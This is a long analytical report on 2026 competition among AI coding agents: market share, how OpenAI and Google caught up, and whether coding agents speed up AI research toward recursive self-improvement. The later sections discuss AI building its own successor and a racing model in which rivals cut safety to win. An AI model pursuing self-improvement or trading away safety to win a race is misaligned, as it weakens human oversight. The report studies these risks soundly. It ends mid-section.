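|---|---|---|---|
| Marked public pull requests, week of November 23 | 1.9 million | 286,000 | 6.6 |
| Developers using the coding agent at work, May–July | 39% | 16% | 2.4 |
| Estimated yearly revenue of the coding agent, August | $15.1 billion | $8.8 billion | 1.7 |
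| Businesses paying the company, October | 44.8% | 40.6% | 1.1 |

The first ratio is too high because much Codex work has no mark identifying it, and the last mostly measures chatbots and other uses. Claude Code's real lead was probably around two to one in the summer. It may have shrunk since, because Codex was growing faster in August.

### What keeps users, and what lets them leave

Flat-rate plans are much cheaper than paying by the token. In June, Amplifying compared the $20 monthly plans with the cost of benchmark tasks at token prices, which was $4.62 per task for Claude Code and $4.33 for Codex. At those prices, a plan pays for itself after four or five tasks a month. Everyday tasks use fewer tokens than benchmark runs at high effort, so the break-even point is higher in practice, but a developer who uses an agent daily will easily pass it. Forrester's *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will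 Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* describes AI usage as still partly subsidized and predicts that the subsidy will end as the labs answer to shareholders.

These plans make it hard for independent companies to compete, since they have to buy the same models by the token. The plans do less to protect the labs from each other. Anthropic and OpenAI both sell plans at $20 and $200 a month, so a Claude Code subscriber can try Codex for $20.

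Usage limits give subscribers a reason to do that. Someone who reaches the weekly limit on Wednesday either stops work or opens a different agent. The labs clearly see limits as a way to compete. In July, OpenAI suspended its five-hour limit and reset everyone's usage. Hours after OpenAI announced 7 million users, Anthropic raised Claude Code's weekly limits by 50% and extended a promotional price for Fable 5, according to 董. Loosening limits requires enough computing power, and OpenAI struggled with the traffic and had to cut the context window from 372,000 tokens to 272,000.

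Bundling favors OpenAI and Microsoft. Anyone who pays for ChatGPT already has Codex, and a company that pays for GitHub can add Copilot through the same contract. Amplifying reports that Copilot has 4.7 million paid users, even though few developers in the *Pragmatic Engineer* survey named it as a favorite.

People disagree about how hard it is for a company to switch coding agents. Rojas argues that switching gets expensive once a team has built its review process, tests and internal tools around one model. In *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*, Ramp's lead economist, Kharazian, argues that Codex does the same tasks more cheaply and that it costs almost nothing to switch. Engineers' behavior in the first half of 2026 supports Rojas. 钛媒体, citing *The Information*, reports that across more than 200 companies tracked by the analytics firm Weave, Claude Code's cost per user more than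 doubled, yet the number of active users tripled.

The technical barriers to switching are low, however. Claude Code and Codex both support the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data, so a company that switches can reuse those connections. JetBrains' editors run Claude's agent, Codex, Copilot and OpenCode in the same chat window. It is harder for a team to transfer what it has learned about how to word requests for a particular model and which mistakes to look for.

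Most developers use several agents. In the *Pragmatic Engineer* survey, 70% used two to four AI tools and another 15% used five or more. Kharazian reports in *Anthropic's breakout month* that 16% of Ramp's businesses were paying both OpenAI and Anthropic early in 2026, up from 8% a year earlier. Still, developers usually rely on one tool for most of their work. JetBrains found that about four in five Claude Code users call it their main AI coding tool. A developer who subscribes to both Claude Code and Codex can move most of her work to Codex in an afternoon. If she keeps both subscriptions, neither a user count nor Ramp's count of paying companies would show the change.

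A change in usage would affect revenue, at least from customers who pay by use. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was metered, according to Freedom Bunker. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that the company's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of the year. The heaviest users have the most to gain from cheaper models, and many have begun to switch to them, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s giant IPO puts the heat on OpenAI*. A few purchasing decisions could therefore change a lab's revenue sharply even if few developers changed their minds about quality.

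### Did share change when quality changed?

If users followed benchmark leads closely, each change in first place would bring a change in market share soon afterward. The record for 2026 is mixed:

| Change in quality | What happened to use and revenue |
|---|---|
| February 5: GPT-5.3-Codex takes the lead on terminal tasks | Codex's weekly users more than triple by early March. Claude Code's estimated revenue quadruples by the end of April. |
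| April 23: GPT-5.5 extends OpenAI's lead | Codex takes about six weeks to gain its next million users, after gaining a million in two weeks earlier in April. |
| June 9: Fable 5 leads APEX-SWE by 24 points | Claude Code's estimated revenue barely grows between early July and early August. |
| July 9: GPT-5.6 reaches the public, ahead on one terminal test and behind on a harder one | Weekly users of OpenAI's agents rise from 6 million to 20 million by late August, with Work included. |
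| September 1–3: Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra come out about level | Spending on Anthropic's tokens through Ramp falls 13% in September. |
| September 22: Opus 5.5 puts Anthropic ahead | In October, token spending through Ramp grows 0.5% for Anthropic and 2.1% for OpenAI. |

The February and July surges are the clearest signs that users respond to new models, but OpenAI made other changes at about the same time. It launched the Codex desktop app in February, and in July it put Codex in front of ChatGPT's huge audience and loosened the limits. GPT-5.5 was a larger step ahead on terminal tasks than GPT-5.3-Codex, but it came without a comparable change in distribution, and user growth slowed.

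Spring 2026 fits least well with the idea that benchmark leads drive sales. OpenAI led on terminal tasks from February to June, and during those months Claude Code's estimated revenue rose from $2.5 billion to more than $14 billion. Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* also shows the share of businesses paying OpenAI falling from 35.8% in October 2025 to 32.3% in April 2026. Ramp has since revised the October 2025 figure to 40.6%, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The October 2026 figure is also 40.6%, so OpenAI seems to have won those customers back over the summer and fall, when Anthropic was ahead or level on the harder terminal tasks.

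The terminal tests may have missed what customers valued, as the praise for Opus 4.6 suggests. But that explanation is circular if "quality" simply means whatever people bought. Alternatively, sales may lag behind quality because companies take months to test a product, sign a contract and train staff. The spring boom may then have been a response to Opus 4.5 the previous November, and OpenAI's spring lead could have helped its sales in the third quarter. There have been so few changes of leader that almost any delay between three and nine months would fit the evidence.

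Third-quarter sales do show OpenAI recovering. They rose from $6.7 billion to $10 billion, or 49%, after growing only 18% in the second quarter, based on figures in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public*. Anthropic's growth slowed from 144% to 47%, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, although its sales, at about $17 billion, were still much larger. (Anthropic counts sales through cloud companies in full and OpenAI doesn't, which affects the totals more than the growth rates.)

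thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes much of Anthropic's slowdown to quality. Users disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, and GPT-6 Astra was impressive. Astra can't explain much of it, since it came out with less than four weeks of the quarter left, and Opus 5 was well ahead of OpenAI's best model on hard terminal tasks in August. Price is at least as good an explanation. OpenAI's revenue from businesses doubled that quarter with the help of discounts meant to undercut Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times. Problems with Fable's data-retention terms, which thezvi also mentions, may have put off some buyers too.

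A lab that cuts its prices or makes its models more efficient can also lose revenue while its agents do more work, so lower spending doesn't necessarily mean that customers are leaving. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that total AI spending through Ramp rose 1.65% in October while the average price per million tokens fell 21%, which implies that customers used about 29% more tokens.

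Labs do seem to lose customers when gaps in quality are larger and last longer. Google's models fell behind on coding tests between the spring and October, and Menlo estimates that its share of business API spending dropped from 21% to 9% in the year to September. Publicity didn't make up for the weaker models. The share of developers who had heard of Antigravity rose from 29% in January to 47% by the summer, but the share using it at work stayed at 6%. Google has since caught up on several tests with Gemini 4 Carbon, so its share of spending should recover during 2027 if customers follow quality with a delay.

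## Why did some labs fall behind in coding agents, and how did they catch up?

OpenAI and Google fell behind even though they had strong models. OpenAI had concentrated on programming contests and neglected the messy code that companies work with. Google spread its computing power across many projects and left too little for coding. Once coding became a priority, OpenAI needed up to a year to match Anthropic on coding tests, and Google needed about six months to catch up with the leaders. Programmers' opinions have changed more slowly than the test scores.

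### OpenAI: good at contests, bad at real projects

OpenAI started early with the first Codex, a model released in 2021 that turned plain English into code and powered the original GitHub Copilot. OpenAI retired the model in 2023, according to *Your Robot Dev Team*, and stopped using the name.

Anthropic then became programmers' favorite. Latent.Space's *How GPT5 + Codex took over Agentic Coding* (2025) dates Anthropic's dominance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025. OpenAI responded with the Codex CLI in April and a cloud-based Codex agent in May. The CLI was OpenAI's first significant open-source tool since 2019 (Fortune, 2025).

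OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in Kantrowitz's interview *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the company fell behind because its models had never been exposed to a real company's codebase, although it always had the best results in programming contests. A contest problem is short and specifies exactly what the program should do, whereas a real project may have thousands of files, conventions that only some of the code follows, and tests that run on only one person's machine.

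Hanson Wang, a former competitive programmer who helped train the 2025 Codex model, said in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Codex Team* that OpenAI's reasoning models had become better than he was at programming contests but weren't good at writing code that a team would merge.

To fix this, OpenAI took o3, its strongest reasoning model at the time, and trained it further with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to good results. The new model, codex-1, learned to match a project's style, write proper tests and describe its pull requests clearly. Alexander Embiricos, the product lead, compared this to giving a brilliant graduate the first three years of job experience. OpenAI also trained the model in containers (sealed-off computer environments) identical to the ones that would run customers' tasks.

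On SWE-bench Verified, codex-1 scored 72.1%, only 2.4 points more than o3. But that benchmark grades code by running tests and ignores style, so it would not have measured much of what codex-1 was trained to improve. This may also be why OpenAI didn't notice it was falling behind, since its usual scores showed little sign of it.

Many early testers didn't find Codex very useful, while OpenAI's staff got good results by giving it lots of tasks at once and keeping whatever worked. The night before launch, engineers ran it four times on a bug that had held them up for hours, and one attempt fixed it. A developer who tried Codex only once would probably have seen it fail.

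Brockman has given two dates for OpenAI's change of direction. In 2025 he said the company had set a goal at the start of that year to build an agentic software engineer by the end of it. In 2026 he told Kantrowitz that OpenAI got very serious about real-world code around the middle of 2025, with a team that looked for gaps and built training environments, including ones where the model gets interrupted in odd ways. The two accounts are consistent if OpenAI set the goal first and the team started later.

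By September 2025, developers could use Codex in the terminal, in code editors, in the cloud and on GitHub. OpenAI had seen its new GPT-5-Codex model work on a single job for up to seven hours, compared with about 30 minutes for the agent it launched in May. Latent.Space, whose writer had early access to GPT-5, called this a great comeback.

That was premature. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November, and in January 2026 Every asked roughly 20 startup founders which AI tools they used daily. Almost all the programmers among them named Claude Code, according to Every's *OpenAI Has Some Catching Up to Do*.

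OpenAI had already caught up on benchmarks. GPT-5.2 came within a point of Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified in December, and GPT-5.3-Codex took the lead on terminal tasks on February 5. These results came 11 to 13 months after OpenAI set its goal, and about five to seven months after the more serious effort began.

The product improved at about the same time. On February 2, OpenAI released a desktop app for running several agents at once, a few weeks after Anthropic released the similar Claude Cowork (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI launches Codex app to bring its coding models*). Every's *Vibe Check* (2026) judged that the app was gaining ground on Claude Code but mainly suited hardcore engineers. Developers also praised GPT-5.3-Codex, although some complained that it got stuck in loops or kept asking for approval instead of finishing (Fast Company, *Inside OpenAI’s fast-growing Codex*).

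In April, OpenAI let Codex operate other programs on a Mac in the background and added a built-in browser, memory of earlier sessions and more than 90 plugins. Some of these features resembled recent additions to Claude Code, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI ratchets up Codex’s agentic capabilities to rival Claude Code* (2026).

OpenAI's most publicized change of course came too late to explain its catch-up on benchmarks, since GPT-5.3-Codex was already ahead on terminal tasks by then. Around March 2026, Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, told staff not to get distracted by "side quests" and called Anthropic's gains a wake-up call, according to Quartz's *OpenAI's top executives are shifting focus toward coding and enterprise*, which relays a *Wall Street Journal* report. OpenAI also dropped its Sora video generator to concentrate computing power on its main models.

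The refocusing may have helped with GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman says Astra was OpenAI's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips used to train AI. In OpenAI's own results, Astra scored 53.3% on the main part of FrontierCode 1.1, which tests whether code is good enough to merge, while Claude Opus 5 scored 53.4%. OpenAI had therefore caught up on the weakness that Wang described in 2025. But it ran Astra with an extra instruction to follow each project's conventions and write clean, mergeable code, so some of the improvement may come from that instruction.

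### Google: a special team and a larger model

By November 2025, Google seemed to have caught up. That month it released Gemini 3 and Antigravity together. Google's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* described the model as the company's best yet for agentic coding. Within a few months, newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI had overtaken Gemini 3.

In April 2026, Google DeepMind formed a "strike team" to improve its coding models. Google co-founder Sergey Brin wrote in a memo that the company "must urgently bridge the gap in agentic execution". Google hasn't published the memo, but the news site The Information quoted it, and other outlets repeated the quote, including TechRadar in *‘We must urgently bridge the gap’*.

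Sebastian Borgeaud, who had led Gemini's pre-training (the first and largest stage of training), headed the team. The team worked on long tasks in which a model has to read a codebase, understand what the user wants and write complete software, according to heise online's *Google forms "Strike Team" to improve its coding AI models*.

The team also tried to get Google's own engineers to use its agents more. Brin pressed staff to use internal agents for multi-step jobs, and a leaderboard tracked how much they used coding tools. Google had mostly built its models for outside customers, but it now put more effort into models trained on its internal code. It can't release these models because they contain trade secrets, but they could help its engineers build better public ones.

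Google had a lot of room to increase the share of its code written by AI. According to McNamee's *Google launches strike team to improve AI coding models*, the head of Claude Code said in January that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of Anthropic's code, while Google's finance chief put Google's share at about 50% in February. The two companies may count differently, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

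In May, Google promised its next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, for June. Bloomberg's *Google grapples with employee skepticism about new Gemini model* reports that Google never released it and has since abandoned it. An analyst quoted in the article says training such a model can cost as much as $400 million.

In July, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that Google needed to improve at coding. He also said that competing at the frontier would take "much larger base models" and was Google's first priority when allocating its AI chips, according to 9to5Google's *What Google has teased about Gemini 4* (2026).

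On August 5, Google reorganized DeepMind. Demis Hassabis, its longtime chief, became chairman, and his deputy Koray Kavukcuoglu took over with the final say on major decisions. Cai reports in *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* that Gemini's two original technical leads, Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals, left to start a company.

Google announced its next flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, on September 30, but at first only selected cybersecurity partners could use it. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presents it as a model for real-world coding, office work and cyber defense. Another model in the family, Gemini 4 Carbon, ranked second on Artificial Analysis' Coding Agent Index in late October, about six months after Google formed the team. In November Google added Gemini 4 Neon, which *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) describes as a cheaper model for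 complex coding.

It is hard to tell whether the strike team or the larger model was responsible for Gemini 4's improvement in coding. Internal tests over the summer showed that Google's delayed flagship was still behind on coding, months after the team started. Gemini 4, built with the same team and a bigger base model, did much better. That suggests the larger model mattered more, but the team had only about two months before the June deadline and presumably learned from what went wrong.

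Google's timing was also lucky. *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra because of security issues. OpenAI therefore released no new top model between early September and mid-November, which made it easier for Google to catch up.

Before the launch, some Google employees told Bloomberg that Gemini 4 did worse on real work than on benchmarks and wasn't particularly good at front-end design (how websites and apps look and feel). Google denied that the model underperformed at coding, and another employee said there was a "large consensus" inside the company that it was at the frontier. Google's October benchmark scores only partly address the criticism, because the employees had said such scores overstated how well the model did real work.

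### Meta and xAI

Meta came to coding agents late. In the spring it was fairly close to the leaders in general ability, but it didn't release Muse Code until August, and its model was then far behind on hard terminal tasks. Muse Wonder, released in October, looks much closer. It is unclear when Meta decided to compete seriously, so we can't tell how long its catch-up has taken.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, has had a harder time. Its Grok models were far behind on hard terminal tasks in July. Buying Cursor in August gave SpaceX a popular editor, a large base of paying programmers and a team with years of experience in coding products. Grok improved quickly, but in late September it was still more than three months behind.

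| Lab | What it had neglected | What it did | Time to a measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Training on real codebases, ease of use | Built realistic training environments, formed a focused team, released new Codex products | 11–13 months from the company goal, or about 5–7 from mid-2025 |
| Google | Computing power for coding, internal use of agents | Formed a special team, trained a larger model, changed its leadership | About 6 months from April 2026 |
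| Meta | A coding product, and probably training on hard coding tasks | Released Muse Code, then Muse Wonder | 2 months from Muse Code's launch, starting date unclear |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Probably a product and its users | Bought Cursor | Still behind 5 weeks after the deal closed |

The times aren't directly comparable because they start from different kinds of events. Google's time starts from when it formed a team, whereas a company goal can exist for months before anyone moves people or chips to support it.

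### Which explanations does the evidence support?

The best-supported explanation for why OpenAI fell behind is that it trained its models on the wrong kind of programming. Wang said so in 2025 and Brockman in 2026, and both were admitting a weakness in their own work. OpenAI also caught up after it built more realistic training tasks, which fits this explanation.

The best-supported explanation for why Google fell behind is that control of Gemini was divided among many project leaders. Two of Cai's sources say that limited computing power and disagreements among these leaders left fewer resources for areas such as coding, and four say that bureaucracy slowed releases. The sources are anonymous and Google declined to comment, but its decision to give one person the final say is consistent with their account.

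OpenAI had a milder version of the same problem. Former employees described computing power moving unpredictably between teams, according to Quartz. Brockman told Kantrowitz that OpenAI had built several slightly different versions of its harness and was merging them into one.

At least among very large companies, how a lab divided its computing power seems to have mattered more than how much it had. A shortage matters mainly because it forces companies to choose between projects. Google designs its own AI chips and still gave coding too little computing power, while OpenAI shut down a famous product partly to free up chips.

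**Attention to consumer chat** probably hurt OpenAI. When Stratechery asked whether ChatGPT's success had been a distraction, Brockman saw "some truth" in the idea that OpenAI was late to agents, though he defended its billion users as an investment. He also said that people who use chat like a search engine may not benefit from a smarter model. If so, OpenAI could learn little from ChatGPT's popularity about whether its models were falling behind on difficult work. However, executives who have just closed side projects have a reason to blame them, and OpenAI had made coding a company goal a year before Simo's speech.

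**A lack of usage data** is a less convincing explanation. The Information reported that ChatGPT became a multibillion-dollar business in large part because programmers used it to write and fix code. OpenAI lacked records of agents working inside real projects, but it could build training environments to replace them. Google fell behind despite having a huge codebase and thousands of engineers.

**Staff preference for a rival's tool** is mostly a symptom of falling behind. McNamee reports that DeepMind researchers thought Anthropic's coding tools were better than Gemini, and that this helped prompt the strike team. The preference can also make the lag worse, because engineers who avoid their own company's agent don't find its faults. OpenAI saw the benefit of internal use in 2025, as its staff relied so heavily on its code-review agent that they got upset when it broke. But there is no direct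 evidence that low internal use caused Google's lag.

**Departures of key researchers** came too late to explain why Google fell behind. Dean and Vinyals left in August 2026, months after Google had fallen behind, and Gemini 4 drew level with the leaders less than three months after they left. Noam Shazeer and Nobel Prize winner John Jumper have also left, according to Bloomberg. Google had already started training Gemini 4 when Dean and Vinyals quit, so the departures could still hurt later models.

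### Why was catching up possible?

Programming suits reinforcement learning unusually well because a computer can check much of the work. A lab takes a project with a known bug, lets the model attempt a fix and runs the tests. In the Latent.Space interview, Brockman said that people might write between one and 100 tasks, and the model might try each one 10,000 times. A hundred tasks would produce a million attempts. A lab with fewer users than the leader can therefore partly make up for the difference with computing power.

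OpenAI's staff described their approach on podcasts within weeks of launching Codex, including the kinds of skills they trained and their use of identical containers. They didn't release their data or code, but a rival could still learn what had worked.

Products are even easier to study, because anyone with a subscription can see how Claude Code plans a job, asks for permission or splits work between agents. OpenAI released the Codex CLI two months after Claude Code came out, and the Codex app a few weeks after Claude Cowork. Copying goes both ways. According to heise online, OpenAI's expansion of Codex prompted Anthropic to launch its Claude Design tool.

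Hiring can also spread know-how, but it seems to have mattered less in these cases. OpenAI hired Peter Steinberger, the independent developer of the popular agent OpenClaw, for his ideas about what people would do with agents. In the accounts above, nobody credits OpenAI's or Google's recovery to people hired from Anthropic. SpaceX acquired a whole company of experienced people and was still behind weeks later, though that is too soon to judge the acquisition.

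### Do a leader's advantages compound?

In theory, a popular coding agent becomes harder to catch up with over time. Its users show the lab where it fails, and the lab uses that to train a better model, which attracts more users. The lab's own engineers also work faster because the agent writes more of their code.

OpenAI caught up on benchmarks despite Anthropic's advantage in user data. In JetBrains' January 2026 survey, six times as many developers used Anthropic's Claude Code at work as used OpenAI's Codex. A few weeks later, GPT-5.3-Codex took the lead on terminal tasks. Google also caught up, even though only 6% of developers used its Antigravity at work.

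User data may matter more for qualities that are hard to test automatically. For example, a script can check whether a button works more reliably than whether the page looks good. Brockman told Kantrowitz that labs have become very good at training models on tasks they can measure, and he admitted that OpenAI still had work to do on front-end design. Bloomberg's sources named the same weakness in Gemini 4.

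The same pattern appears in the complaints that GPT-6.2 Astra was poor at guessing what users wanted. Millions of real sessions might help a lab improve at this. If so, Anthropic could keep an advantage with users that most benchmarks don't show, though the evidence is still anecdotal.

AI-written code gives a lab a limited advantage because coding is only part of engineers' work. Embiricos recalled a statistic that it takes up about 35% of their time. If AI instantly did all of that coding at one lab and half of it at another, the first lab's engineers would finish a job in 65% of the original time and the second's in 82.5%, making the first lab about 27% faster. Over six months, the first lab would gain roughly a month and a half of extra work, which the second could partly make up by copying what the first had already worked out.

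This is a rough estimate. Agents now also test and review code, which would increase the advantage, but time spent checking their work and waiting for chips would reduce it. The published shares of AI-written code are also hard to interpret. OpenAI's 80% could mean that AI writes 80% of the lines or that it plays some part in 80% of the work, as The Next Web points out in *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code*.

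Google's recovery is some evidence against the idea that leads compound quickly. Google started with about half as much AI-written code as Anthropic and still narrowed the gap between April and October. It was also pushing its engineers to use agents during those months, so its disadvantage probably shrank. A large company can therefore gain ground on a lead of this kind in half a year, but this doesn't rule out stronger compounding as agents take over more of the work.

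The cost of training may be a bigger obstacle for new competitors than the leader's advantage in data. OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs for Astra, and Google needed a model larger than any of its previous Pro models. Few companies can afford training on that scale. But Moonshot AI, a much smaller company, still reached first place on a hard terminal test in November, so the cost hasn't kept out every smaller company.

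## Does competition in coding agents speed up the wider AI race?

Competition in coding agents probably does speed up the wider race, because the agents that labs sell to programmers also help the labs build their next models. The best outside estimate is that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had been up to October 2025, mostly because of its own AI. How much of this speedup comes from rivalry is less clear, since a lab with no competitors would use such a tool too. The evidence is mixed on whether rivalry leads labs to skimp on safety.

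### How a coding agent helps build its successor

Much of the work of building an AI model is programming. Staff write the code that cleans the data, spreads training across thousands of chips, sets practice tasks for reinforcement learning and tests the result. A good coding agent can therefore feed into its own replacement:

1. A lab trains a model that is good at programming.
2. Its researchers use the model to write training code, set up experiments and analyze results.
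3. They get through more ideas each month and keep the ones that work.
4. The next model arrives sooner or is better, and it does a larger share of the work on the one after that.

The extreme version, in which AI develops its successor without any human help, is called recursive self-improvement, or RSI.

Sales add a second loop, because revenue pays for computing power. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the frontier companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026. Growth has since slowed. In the third quarter, revenue grew 47% at Anthropic and 49% at OpenAI, an annual rate of a little under fivefold. Coding products bring in a large part of this money, so a lab that loses programmers as customers has less to spend on chips.

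Google's leaders had the first loop in mind when they set out to catch up. In an April memo reported by TechRadar, Sergey Brin told staff that "to win the final sprint" they had to turn Google's models into "primary developers" of code. Brin sees better coding as a step toward an AI that can improve itself, according to heise online. That month, as Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos, he urged hundreds of DeepMind employees to move faster, a person familiar with the meeting told Reuters.

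The memo is good evidence of motive, since it treats coding as a way to win a larger race, but it provides little evidence on whether the loop works. According to the personal blog post *2027* by therandomarchivist, Brin said in October that Google was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", and Sundar Pichai told investors that AI was already speeding up Google's training and releases. Neither gave a number that outsiders could check.

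### Where the loop can stall

Suppose a new model takes 12 months to build: five months of writing code, five of waiting for experiments and training runs, and two of deciding what to try. An agent that cuts the coding to one month shortens the project to eight months, which makes the lab 1.5 times as fast. Even instant coding would leave the other seven months, so faster coding alone could make the lab at most about 1.7 times as fast.

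Computing power is the most obvious limit. An agent can write 100 experiments in an afternoon, but the lab needs chips to run both the agent and the experiments. *Research acceleration* values the median OpenAI researcher's agent use in October at $2,400 a day at list prices, up 62% in a month. That is about $600,000 over 250 working days. At the 90th percentile, the figure was $23,000 a day. OpenAI's actual costs are presumably lower, but the agents still use chips that could otherwise run experiments.

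Coding agents can also help a lab do more with the chips it already has. Anthropic tests how much each new model can speed up a piece of training code. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, while Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times as fast in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. The code a lab uses for real training runs probably has much less waste to remove.

Running experiments is harder to delegate to agents than monitoring them. OpenAI's agents are good at monitoring training runs, but they succeeded at only 35% of the tasks that involved launching one. Some waiting is also unavoidable. To learn how a model behaves after six weeks of training, a researcher has to train it for six weeks or rely on a smaller experiment that may be misleading.

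AI models are weakest at judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that OpenAI's agents also struggle with research judgment and planning experiments. Poor judgment makes the chip shortage worse, since an agent that picks bad experiments wastes computing power faster than a person could.

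### How much faster is research already?

The most detailed measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5 after 11 weeks with access to Anthropic's internal data and about 15 interviews with staff. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes its main findings at length. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judges that progress has roughly doubled in speed, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

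METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speed-up. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's best guess that Anthropic's use of AI accounts for about 80% of it. On that estimate, AI alone would have raised the pace to roughly 1.8 times the old one. But if coding takes about 35% of engineers' time, as Alexander Embiricos of OpenAI recalled, even instant coding would raise the pace only to about 1.5 times the old one. So either coding takes up a larger share of engineers' time at Anthropic, or the agents help with much more than coding. At the low end of METR's range, though, faster coding would be enough to explain AI's whole contribution.

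The estimate covers well-specified tasks that a computer or a language model can grade. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani also report METR's caveat that Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent gains look bigger. METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop further progress within 12 months, but it changed its mind about individual bottlenecks several times as more data came in.

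Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. That reason is sensible, but it means rivalry is making the most important measurement of the race harder to verify.

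Other measures give very different numbers:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Pace of capability gains at Anthropic, METR's judgment | About 2 times |
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer, compared with 2021–2025 | 8 times |
| Anthropic staff's own productivity with its best internal model, self-reported | About 12 times |
| Share of their team that OpenAI researchers would give up to keep coding agents for three months | 40% (equivalent to about 1.7 times the staff) |

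The 12-fold figure comes from informal Slack polls and interviews, and is double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. Developers in METR's 2025 trial misjudged their own speed, so self-reports are weak evidence. Anthropic acknowledges in *When AI builds itself* that the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In July, Thomas Kwa argued in one of METR's *Notes* that the rise still implies coding agents make individual researchers more than twice as productive.

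Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains why large figures are hard to believe. A literal fourfold gain would mean that AI helps as much as if every employee did four hours of work in each hour, including hours spent in meetings or thinking. The OpenAI answer implies a smaller gain, since if 60 people with agents are worth 100 without, each person produces about 1.7 times as much. A lab's progress should speed up by less than that, because the gain is like adding staff without adding chips.

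Models that anyone can buy are improving quickly too. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. Naam objects that the length of tasks OpenAI's agents can reliably do in real research has grown much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. His objection also counts somewhat against the doubling at Anthropic, because METR relied on benchmark scores there too.

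The METR report has changed some forecasts. In August, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, said its timelines had barely moved. In November, it concluded that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless the labs deliberately slow down. The group relied mainly on the estimated speed-up at one lab, so its new forecast doesn't independently confirm that speed-up. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a 2027 arrival at a little under 50%.

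### A race where a smaller lead means less safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) presents the best-known model of how a race could affect safety. In the model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

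A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI is safe, and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins safely, while if e is 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by Δ, and the leader chooses safety level s. The runner-up can win only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below s, so winning is worth at most s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up holds back only if s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses the smaller of Δ/e and 1 as its safety level.

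With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.4, the leader chooses a safety of 0.8, which leaves a 20% chance of disaster. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the leader chooses 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. If it stayed at 0.8, the runner-up could win with a safety of just under 0.7, and would choose to, because winning that way is worth almost 0.7 to it and letting the leader win is worth only 0.4. If the enmity were 0.1, the leader could be completely safe even with the smaller lead.

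The model also implies that knowing more about rivals' capabilities makes the race more dangerous. Public leaderboards provide this kind of information, although some capabilities remain hidden in unreleased models.

This model depends on there being one race with one winner, but so far the lead in coding agents has changed hands often, and the runner-up still earns billions. Precautions don't always drive customers away either, since few companies want an agent that might delete their files. The model fits better if the labs believe that self-improving AI will soon produce a permanent winner, and Brin's phrase "final sprint" suggests that he believes this.

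### Why level rivals innovate harder

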